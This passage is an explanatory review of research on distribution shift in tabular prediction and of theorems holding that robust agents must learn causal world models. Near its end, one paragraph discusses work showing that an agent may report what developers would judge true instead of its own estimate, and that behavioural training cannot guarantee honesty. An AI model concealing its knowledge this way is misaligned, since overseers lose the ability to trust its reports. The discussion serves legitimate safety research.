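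Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on the 15 TableShift tasks, and none consistently beat boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy in new environments, but mainly because they were less accurate in the training environment. Across models and tasks, accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in the new environment had a correlation of 0.81.

Results in image classification have been similar. Nastl and Hardt recount that in a large 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, no method, including IRM and REx, systematically beat standard training.

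### Checks on the sorting

Nastl and Hardt expected that they had misclassified some inputs, so they trained another 460,000 models to test whether this mattered. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added other inputs to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. In 15 tasks, none of the reduced causal sets or random subsets significantly beat the full set of inputs in the new environment.

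These checks make it unlikely that a single mistake produced the result. They are less able to rule out several mistakes at once, because 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets, and 500 random subsets are unlikely to include the true set of causes.

The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Every subset of inputs that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill obviously affects whether the pupil answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt left the explanation to future work.

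One possible reason is that schools teach skills in different orders. Suppose pupils at the training schools have practised rounding but not fractions, while pupils at the new schools have practised fractions but not rounding. A model that learned "rounding is easy, fractions are hard" would then do worse at the new schools than one that ignored the skill. The missing cause would be what each school has taught, and leaving it out would make the skill's effect look unstable even though the skill is a real cause.

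Nastl and Hardt doubt that typical tabular data satisfy the assumptions behind the theorems about causal predictors, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks on which these methods succeed. There are several competing explanations for why the assumptions fail.

### Causes that nobody recorded

When the clinic in the blood-sugar example did not record exercise, the sensor partly made up for the missing cause. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such a proxy helps. In their example, the target Y has a recorded cause C and an unrecorded cause H, and both also affect another variable X:

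Y := H + C + noise

X := H − C + noise

Let H, C and both noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding C to X gives H plus noise, so the two inputs together provide a noisy measurement of H, the missing cause. The model with only the recorded cause predicts C, and the least-squares model with both inputs predicts 1.5C + 0.5X. The table shows both models' average squared errors without refitting.

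| Change | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| The noise variance of X rises from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both of the last two | 6 | 3.5 |

A shift in the missing cause hurts both models, but it hurts the one without the proxy more. The proxy does harm only when it becomes a much worse reading of H. If β is the weight on X in the fitted model and m is the change in the average of H since training, Zuo and Wang show that C alone is better exactly when

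Var(X) − Var(C) > (2 + (2 − β)m²) / β

Here β is 0.5, so the threshold is 4 + 3m². The left-hand side is 2 in training and 6 once X becomes noisier. A value of 6 exceeds the threshold of 4 when m is 0, but not the threshold of 16 when m is 2. When m is 0, the noise variance of X has to more than triple before dropping the proxy helps.

The variances on the left can be computed without labels, so Zuo and Wang propose choosing the inputs separately for each new environment. Their method fits one model for each subset of inputs on the pooled training data. It then uses many training environments to learn which subset works best given the averages, variances and correlations of an environment's inputs.

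Unlabelled data cannot always show whether to use the proxy, as with the sensor fault and the drug in the blood-sugar example. Suppose the variance of the proxy, X, rises by 4. If the extra variation comes from H, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If the extra variation is noise in X, the error is 2 without X and 2.5 with it. When the variables are normally distributed, C and X have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no rule based on the inputs alone can choose correctly in both.

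The gains on real data were modest. One test used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and using four weather measurements as inputs. The method's average squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for both ordinary least squares and anchor regression. Invariant causal prediction found no stable input in any round, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A model that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4.

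In the other test, the models predicted the logarithm of people's income in US states that were not in their training data. The errors were 0.614 for the adaptive method and 0.617 for least squares, a difference that Zuo and Wang call small relative to the variation between groups of states.

If the data omit some causes of the target, that would explain why feature sets limited to causes predicted so little in Nastl and Hardt's study, and why adding even effects of the target improved accuracy in new environments. It would not explain why proxies for the missing causes remained reliable across those environments.

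### Whether the shifts were too mild

A causal predictor outperforms other models only if the relations between the target and the other inputs break down badly enough, as the break-even calculation for the blood-sugar sensor showed. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this in simulations. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour standard training because their shifts leave the non-causal correlations intact.

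In 11 of the 15 TableShift tasks, the best boosted-tree model lost less than 7 points of accuracy in the new environment, and for income and unemployment it lost about 1.3 points. In the other four, the losses were 11 to 34 points. Nastl and Hardt used three of these four, and even there, models with all inputs did best.

However, accuracy can fall simply because the new cases are harder to classify, which affects causal and non-causal models alike. A large loss therefore does not necessarily mean that non-causal relations have broken down. The four tasks with the largest losses were also the four in which the frequency of the target changed most. Across all tasks and models, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between this change and the loss.

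If the non-causal relations had broken down, models that relied on them should have lost more accuracy than causal models. But models using all inputs lost significantly less than causal models in seven tasks. They lost significantly more only when predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model gave nearly everyone the same prediction and so had little accuracy to lose.

The non-causal relations therefore seem to have held up in most of these tasks. This is unsurprising, since nobody chose the environments to disrupt them. Diabetes presumably raises blood pressure in people of every race, so dividing patients by race leaves that mechanism largely unchanged. The results provide little evidence about shifts that do disrupt non-causal relations, such as a fault that mixes up sensor readings.

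### How often P(Y|X) changes

A causal predictor's guarantee also fails if the target responds differently to its recorded causes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, measured such changes in US census data. They produced 7,650 shifts by training models in one state and testing them in another, for every pair of states and three targets: high income, a recent change of address, and public health insurance among people on low incomes.

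An extension of the WhyShift benchmark splits a model's loss of performance on each source-target pair into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). It attributes most of the loss to changes in P(Y|X). The original benchmark, by Liu and colleagues (2023), covered 169 pairs.

The evidence is narrower than the number of shifts suggests. All the data come from one survey in one country. The plotted results cover only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest losses from P(Y|X), about a fifth of the total, so they would show large changes in P(Y|X) even if most pairs did not. The income task also had only 9 inputs, compared with 23 in Nastl and Hardt's version, and leaving out more causes makes P(Y|X) more likely to differ between states.

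Gardner and colleagues tentatively concluded the opposite, that covariate shift might account for much of the remaining loss of accuracy. Their evidence was that changes in a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in P(X) in TableShift. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so their distribution shifts when P(X) does, whatever happens to P(Y|X). The correlation therefore cannot show whether the loss of accuracy came from a change in P(X) or in P(Y|X).

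Zeng and colleagues also turned each person's record into text, used a language model to convert the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on these numbers. In the insurance task, giving the network 32 labelled examples from the new state raised its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.2 points on average over all pairs. Over the 500 pairs with the largest changes in P(Y|X), the average gain was 5.4 points. This supports their reading, because new labels should help most where the old relation between X and Y no longer holds.

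Zeng and colleagues report that their adapted network clearly outperformed TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model pretrained to make predictions directly from a table of examples. TabPFN could use only 1,024 training examples, while the other models trained on the original state had 20,000, so its lower scores may be due to this limit as much as to any weakness under distribution shift.

P(Y|X) may change because of an unrecorded cause. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, whose eligibility rules differ by state.

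Effects of the target can still be useful in such a case. Suppose one state gives food stamps to families with incomes below $30,000 and another to those below $40,000. A model that learned the first rule would wrongly predict that a family on $35,000 in the second state doesn't get food stamps. If children in families with food stamps automatically get free school meals in both states, a record of free meals, which are an effect of the target, would correct the mistake.

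### Hidden confounding

According to Reddy and colleagues, models that use all inputs do well because hidden variables affect both the inputs and the target. When the distribution of such a variable shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. Inputs that carry information about the hidden variable then improve predictions, whether or not they cause the target. In simulations built to have this kind of shift, adding such inputs reduced the error.

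Their main evidence from real data is that all these distributions differed between environments in eight TableShift datasets. They measured the differences as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their figures for P(Y|X) cannot be right. Seven of the eight estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13, but knowing the environment can reduce uncertainty about a yes-or-no target by at most 1 bit.

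The four quantities must also satisfy an identity, with E for the environment:

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

For food stamps, the other three estimates are 0.108, 0.030 and 0.126, so the change in P(Y|X) should be 0.048, compared with the reported 2.118. Calculated the same way, the changes across the eight datasets range from 0.02 to 0.42. If the other estimates are sound, P(Y|X) changed in all eight, but usually by much less than Reddy and colleagues report.

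Even accurate figures would not establish hidden confounding, because a change in the target's mechanism or in who is included in the data could produce the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to generate candidates for the hidden variables. One candidate was a state's economic policies, which plausibly affect both household income and food stamps, though nobody measured this.

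They also argue mathematically that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn relations specific to each environment. The proof relies on the claim that, when the inputs affect the target, knowing the inputs cannot make the environment more informative about the target. This is not true in general. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals get a drug. At one hospital, the patients who get the drug recover and the others do not. At the other, the reverse happens. Half the patients recover at each hospital, so the hospital alone gives no information about recovery, but the hospital and whether a patient got the drug together determine it.

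It is still reasonable to suspect hidden confounding in social and medical data. This explanation overlaps with that of missing causes, since a hidden confounder is a missing cause that also affects the recorded inputs. Comparing accuracy cannot distinguish the two explanations, and both predict that proxies will help as long as they stay linked to the missing variable.

### Environments as reweightings of one another

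Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation that does not assume hidden variables. If every environment contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others. Standard models often come close to the best classifier on tabular data with few inputs, so they would not need causal knowledge to do well in the other environments.

This works if the weights depend only on the inputs, which makes the shift a covariate shift. Suppose 30% of people with one set of characteristics have a high income, as do 70% of people with another set. The best classifier predicts a high income only for the second group, however large each group is. If the ratio of high to low earners is instead three times as large in both groups in a new state, the first group's odds of a high income rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 56%. The best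 classifier then predicts a high income for both groups.

The explanation predicts Gardner and colleagues' finding that models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in the new one, and it explains why discarding inputs doesn't help. It conflicts with the evidence that P(Y|X) differs between states, although small differences may not affect accuracy. For example, if the probability of an outcome changes from 70% to 60%, the best classification stays the same.

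### Where causal information has helped

Some recent results are more favourable, though none shows that a model should use only direct causes. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds new inputs by combining existing ones, for example by multiplying or dividing them. The software first learns an approximate causal graph, then favours combinations of inputs that the graph marks as direct or indirect causes of the target, but it can still use the other inputs.

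Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE under two kinds of shift. In the first, they altered the inputs artificially in a way that preserved the mechanisms by construction, and CAFE's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as its strongest rivals' did. In the second, they used census data, training in California and testing in Texas and Ohio, or training on 2014 and testing on 2018. They acknowledge that nothing guaranteed the mechanisms stayed the same across the census shifts. CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three census shifts, a rival that builds inputs without a causal graph did worse than a model using the raw inputs.

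The census result is more relevant, but it does not show how much the causal graph contributed, because the rival method also differs from CAFE in other ways. In separate tests without a shift, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the graph with a grouping based on correlations. Performance fell by 8% on a white wine dataset and by 3% on a house price dataset, so the graph seems to help find useful inputs even when the distribution stays the same.

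Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, search for sets of inputs that predict well on average and about equally well in every training environment. They report that this gives better accuracy under distribution shift than standard ways of selecting inputs. Their training environments show covariate shift, which the researchers either constructed or observed in the data. Because the method selects inputs for stable performance, it can keep one that is an effect of the target if it predicts reliably.

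Nastl and Hardt themselves point to four tasks where other researchers have reported benefits from causal methods. Two involve images, including photographs of wild animals. The other two are using the pneumonia model described earlier for patients outside the hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a hospital changes its record-keeping software. In both medical tasks, researchers can name the process that changed before choosing the inputs, which they could not do for a new state or school.

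## Whether an agent that copes with shifts must have a causal model

In the TableShift tasks, standard models coped with new environments without any information about causes, but each task had only one kind of shift. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to cope with nearly all shifts. They prove that if an agent chooses almost the best action after each of a very large set of interventions on a causal model, it must have learned an approximation of that model. If its choices are always optimal, it must have learned the model exactly.

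The idea that good control requires a model is older. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often cited in support, but Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state in a fixed way, and that this response may be trivial.

### The decision task

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who must decide whether to prescribe pain relief but cannot observe the diseases that cause the pain. In a simplified version with invented figures, 20% of patients have an infection, which can cause inflammation. Inflammation affects 62.5% of infected patients and 25% of the others. Pain relief has a value of 1 unit for a patient with inflammation and, because of side effects, −1 unit for a patient without it.

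A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. This doctor observes nothing about individual patients, so the policy is whether to give the drug to everybody on the ward. Regret is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus the average payoff of the agent's policy, both measured after the shift. On the usual ward, 32.5% of patients have inflammation, so giving everybody the drug loses 0.35 units per patient. The best policy is to withhold it, and a doctor who gives it has a regret of 0.35.

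The theorem covers local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value. They include fixing the value, adding a constant to it, or swapping "present" and "absent". The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply different interventions with chosen probabilities. Fixing a variable's value cuts the arrows into that variable, but Richens and Everitt treat this as a shift within the same causal model.

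"Robust agents learn causal world models" defines an agent as a map from each shift to the policy the agent would follow under it. An analyst who knows this map, the list of variables and the payoffs can work out the arrows and probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. This theorem holds for almost all causal models in which the best policy depends on the distribution. One exception is a model in which some variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, because that variable does not affect which action is best.

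Requiring low regret after every shift is stricter than requiring the smallest worst-case error. In the blood-sugar example, the causal predictor had the smallest worst-case error, but its regret in the unchanged clinic was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the doctor learns that everybody on the ward now has the infection, and decides to give the drug. The analyst can infer that the drug's average benefit is positive, but not how large it is.

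To measure it, the analyst mixes this shift with one whose payoff is known. If nobody has inflammation, giving the drug is worth −1. Let the first shift have weight q and the second 1 − q, and let A be the unknown payoff. The average payoff of giving the drug is then

qA − (1 − q)

An optimal doctor withholds the drug when q is small and starts giving it when this expression reaches zero. If the doctor switches at q = 0.8, then A = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Since A equals the share of patients with inflammation minus the share without it, 62.5% of infected patients must have inflammation.

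This matches the paper's construction. If B is the known payoff, the switching point is q = 1/(1 − A/B), which is 0.8 for A = 0.25 and B = −1. One sentence in the proof outline reverses which action is best on either side of this point, but the full proof is correct. To locate the switch, the algorithm draws weights at random and counts how often the agent chooses the action that is best under the known shift. In the example, the doctor would withhold the drug for 80% of the weights.

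Two more comparisons recover the rest of the model:

| Shift of interest | Known shift in the mixture | Weight at the switch | Payoff of the drug | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has the infection | Nobody has inflammation | 0.80 | 0.25 | 62.5% of infected patients have inflammation |
| Nobody has the infection | Everybody has inflammation | 0.67 | −0.50 | 25% of uninfected patients have inflammation |
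| No change to the ward | Everybody has inflammation | 0.74 | −0.35 | 20% of patients have the infection |

The first two rows show that infection affects inflammation, and since the graph has no loops, inflammation can't also affect infection. The last row uses the first two results, which imply that 20% of patients must be infected in a ward with an average payoff of −0.35. The general proof also works backwards, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes.

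### Agents that make mistakes

If the doctor is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, the switch in the first row may come anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. An analyst who took the observed switch as exact would estimate the rate of inflammation among infected patients at somewhere between 60% and 66%. The corresponding range for uninfected patients is 21% to 29%. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to the permitted regret when the regret is small.

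The two ranges are far enough apart to show that infection affects inflammation. If infection raised the rate only from 60% to 62.5%, the analyst could not be sure the arrow existed and would leave it out. The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones. If the permitted regret were 1, a doctor who always gave the drug would satisfy the bound, so the analyst would learn nothing from the doctor's choices.

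Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated causal models, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and two possible actions. Their simulated agent took the better action, except when the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case it chose at random. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in payoff between the two actions before the shift, the method found the correct arrow in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

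This is good evidence that the recovery method tolerates mistakes in small models. But the simulated agent did not learn anything, and the algorithm had the correct list of variables and the payoffs from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that training produces such agents, or that the method works when the analyst has left out a variable.

### Knowing which shift has occurred

The doctor in the example never sees patients' symptoms but still responds correctly to every shift, because someone reports each shift to the doctor directly. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, which are part of the world they act in.

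Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unknown shift is harder than coping with a known one. An agent that has low regret without being told what the shift is could ignore that information if it were given, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

The logic is correct, but few uninformed agents can meet the condition. Without symptoms or a report, the doctor has to give the drug with the same probability r on every ward. The regret is r if nobody has inflammation and 1 − r if everybody does, so it is at least 0.5 after one of these shifts. Symptoms would help only if they revealed what had changed. In the blood-sugar example, a sensor fault and a new drug could produce identical unlabelled data but require different predictions, so an agent with only those data could not have low regret after both.

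A message such as "everybody has the infection" also supplies some of the causal vocabulary. To use it, an agent must already connect it to the variable that the analyst calls infection. The theorem is about what else an agent must know once it understands such messages.

### What the training data must contain

If an agent must have a causal model, its training has to provide enough information to learn one. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with both covariate shift and label shift involves solving a causal discovery problem, even if the task doesn't mention it.

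In the August data from the first section's cough example, 0.1% of all patients and about 0.9% of those who coughed had pneumonia. Suppose that dust then makes everybody cough. If pneumonia causes coughs, a cough is no longer evidence of pneumonia, and the right prediction is 0.1%. If coughs caused pneumonia, the right prediction would still be 0.9%. The August data fit both graphs equally well, so no learning algorithm could get the right answer from them without further assumptions.

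Unlabelled data from new environments can help. For instance, if a change in the rate of pneumonia also changes how many people cough, this is evidence for the arrow from pneumonia to coughs. The theorem does not show that ordinary training will find such evidence. As Richens and Everitt note, an agent can have an incentive to learn a causal model and still be unable to learn it from its data.

### Coping with fewer shifts

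The set of shifts in the theorem is very large. With mixtures, it includes every possible joint distribution of the variables. Even without mixtures, each yes-or-no variable can be left alone, fixed at either value, or reversed, so 20 such variables allow about a trillion combinations.

Many practical shifts are much narrower. Suppose the doctor faces only changes in how common the infection is. These changes are exogenous, so the system is fixed in the strict sense used earlier. The best policy is to give the drug when more than two-thirds of patients have the infection. A doctor who knew only this threshold would have no regret after any such change.

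But the threshold does not determine the two inflammation rates. It would also be two-thirds if the rates were 55% for infected patients and 40% for uninfected patients, or 70% and 10%. An agent therefore needs to know only one fact about how inflammation responds to infection to perform perfectly under every exogenous change. It needs the full model when the shifts also act on inflammation itself.

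Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts must still have learned some of the causal relations in the full model, but they do not prove how many. The good results of standard models on tabular data are compatible with the theorem, since those models never had to cope with anything like its full set of shifts.

### Actions that change what happens next

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's action does not affect any other variable that influences the payoff. Pain relief satisfies this assumption if it makes patients more comfortable without affecting the infection or the inflammation, but an antibiotic does not, because it affects the infection. Most prediction tasks satisfy the assumption. Most robotics tasks violate it, as does the lending example, where the bank's interest rates affect whether borrowers default.

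Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without it. Their method for recovering the causal model can also use causal relations that the analyst already knows. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

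This removes the restriction to passive prediction. The agents in the theorem still have to adapt to distribution shifts, and the recovery method still needs a source of optimal policies.

### What the theorem leaves open about the inside of an agent

Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an analyst can calculate the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not store the model in a recognisable form or consult it before acting.

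A doctor with a printed list of the best action for every shift would satisfy the theorem. The list would contain the switch at 0.8, from which anyone could calculate that 62.5% of infected patients have inflammation, but it need not state that percentage. Such a list would be impossibly long for a realistic set of variables, so a compact causal model may be a more plausible way to achieve this performance. That argument is about memory and learning, which the theorem does not cover.

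*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets an analyst assign numerical values to outcomes from a person's consistent choices between gambles, even if the person has no such numbers in mind. The recovered model also depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Asking an agent about salt intake and blood pressure would produce a different graph from asking the same agent about diet and cardiovascular risk.

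Evidence about internal structure has to come from examining the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and altering it changed the predicted moves accordingly. This shows that the network uses information about the current state of the game, but it is weaker evidence for a causal model, which must also describe how one variable responds to another.

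### New goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that pursue many different goals in an environment that never changes. A world model here is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

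The goals can consist of several sub-goals in sequence. If the agent can reach goals with up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time. If an agent performs as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, this probability can be estimated from the agent to within 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only half as often allows the same accuracy if it can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals. But for a transition with a probability of only 0.1%, the error bound for the first agent is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the probability itself.

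In the proof, the analyst again gives the agent a choice between two options, here two incompatible ways to satisfy a goal, and the agent's choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model, since even optimal choices for such goals place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

This theorem does not replace the one from 2024. It assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, but a rusted hinge changes them, and an agent with an accurate model of the old door may then fail. Transition probabilities can also be insufficient to determine causal relations. If infection and inflammation always change within the same time step, a model may predict both correctly without showing which causes the other.

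### Extensions and objections from 2026

Both theorems assume that the agent performs well in the worst case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that it performs well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random. One such goal asks the agent to bet on whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts. If the better bet wins 75% of the time and the agent wins 10% less often than the best possible agent, it must choose the worse bet 15% of the time. The agent's choices across many values of k give an estimate of the transition probability.

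Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. Good performance then requires a memory that separates histories with different likely futures, although it may not determine the underlying transition probabilities. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, return such an agent repeatedly to roughly the same situation and so recover a model of what it will observe.

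Even perfect choices cannot reveal what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. Suppose 50% of severe cases recover with a drug and 30% without it. The drug might save 20% of patients and harm none, or save 50% and prevent another 30% from recovering. Both possibilities give the same results for every intervention, so the transition probabilities cannot distinguish them. Nayebi proves this in general. He also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that never affect how well it meets its goals.

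Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that this literature often reduces a world model to transition probabilities. They want a causal world model to also represent objects and the relations between them. They warn that a predicted result of an action is its causal effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the result. For example, if the ward records in the first section left out severity, a model trained on them would mispredict the result of treating everybody. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent sees the full state.

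An agent may also have a causal model without reporting it honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the definition of an agent as a map from shifts to policies, and describe a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers cannot observe sunshine, so they cannot directly check answers about it. One agent gives its own best estimate, while another gives the answer the developers would judge true. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, both agents receive the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

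The Richens–Everitt method infers the model from the agent's choices instead of asking direct questions, but the analyst needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the doctor in the example secretly cared about the cost of the drug, the switching points would move and the analyst would calculate the wrong probabilities.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* suggests applying the method to a language model by describing each shift in text and asking for a decision. It does not carry out the test, and Richens and Everitt's own experiment used simulated choices, so neither provides direct evidence about current language-model agents. To measure regret in such a test, researchers would need to know the system's true causal model. The shifts would also have to be absent from the language model's training text. If that text covered the effect of infection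 on inflammation, for example, the model could answer correctly from memory, which would show medical knowledge but not whether the model could learn a new system's causes.
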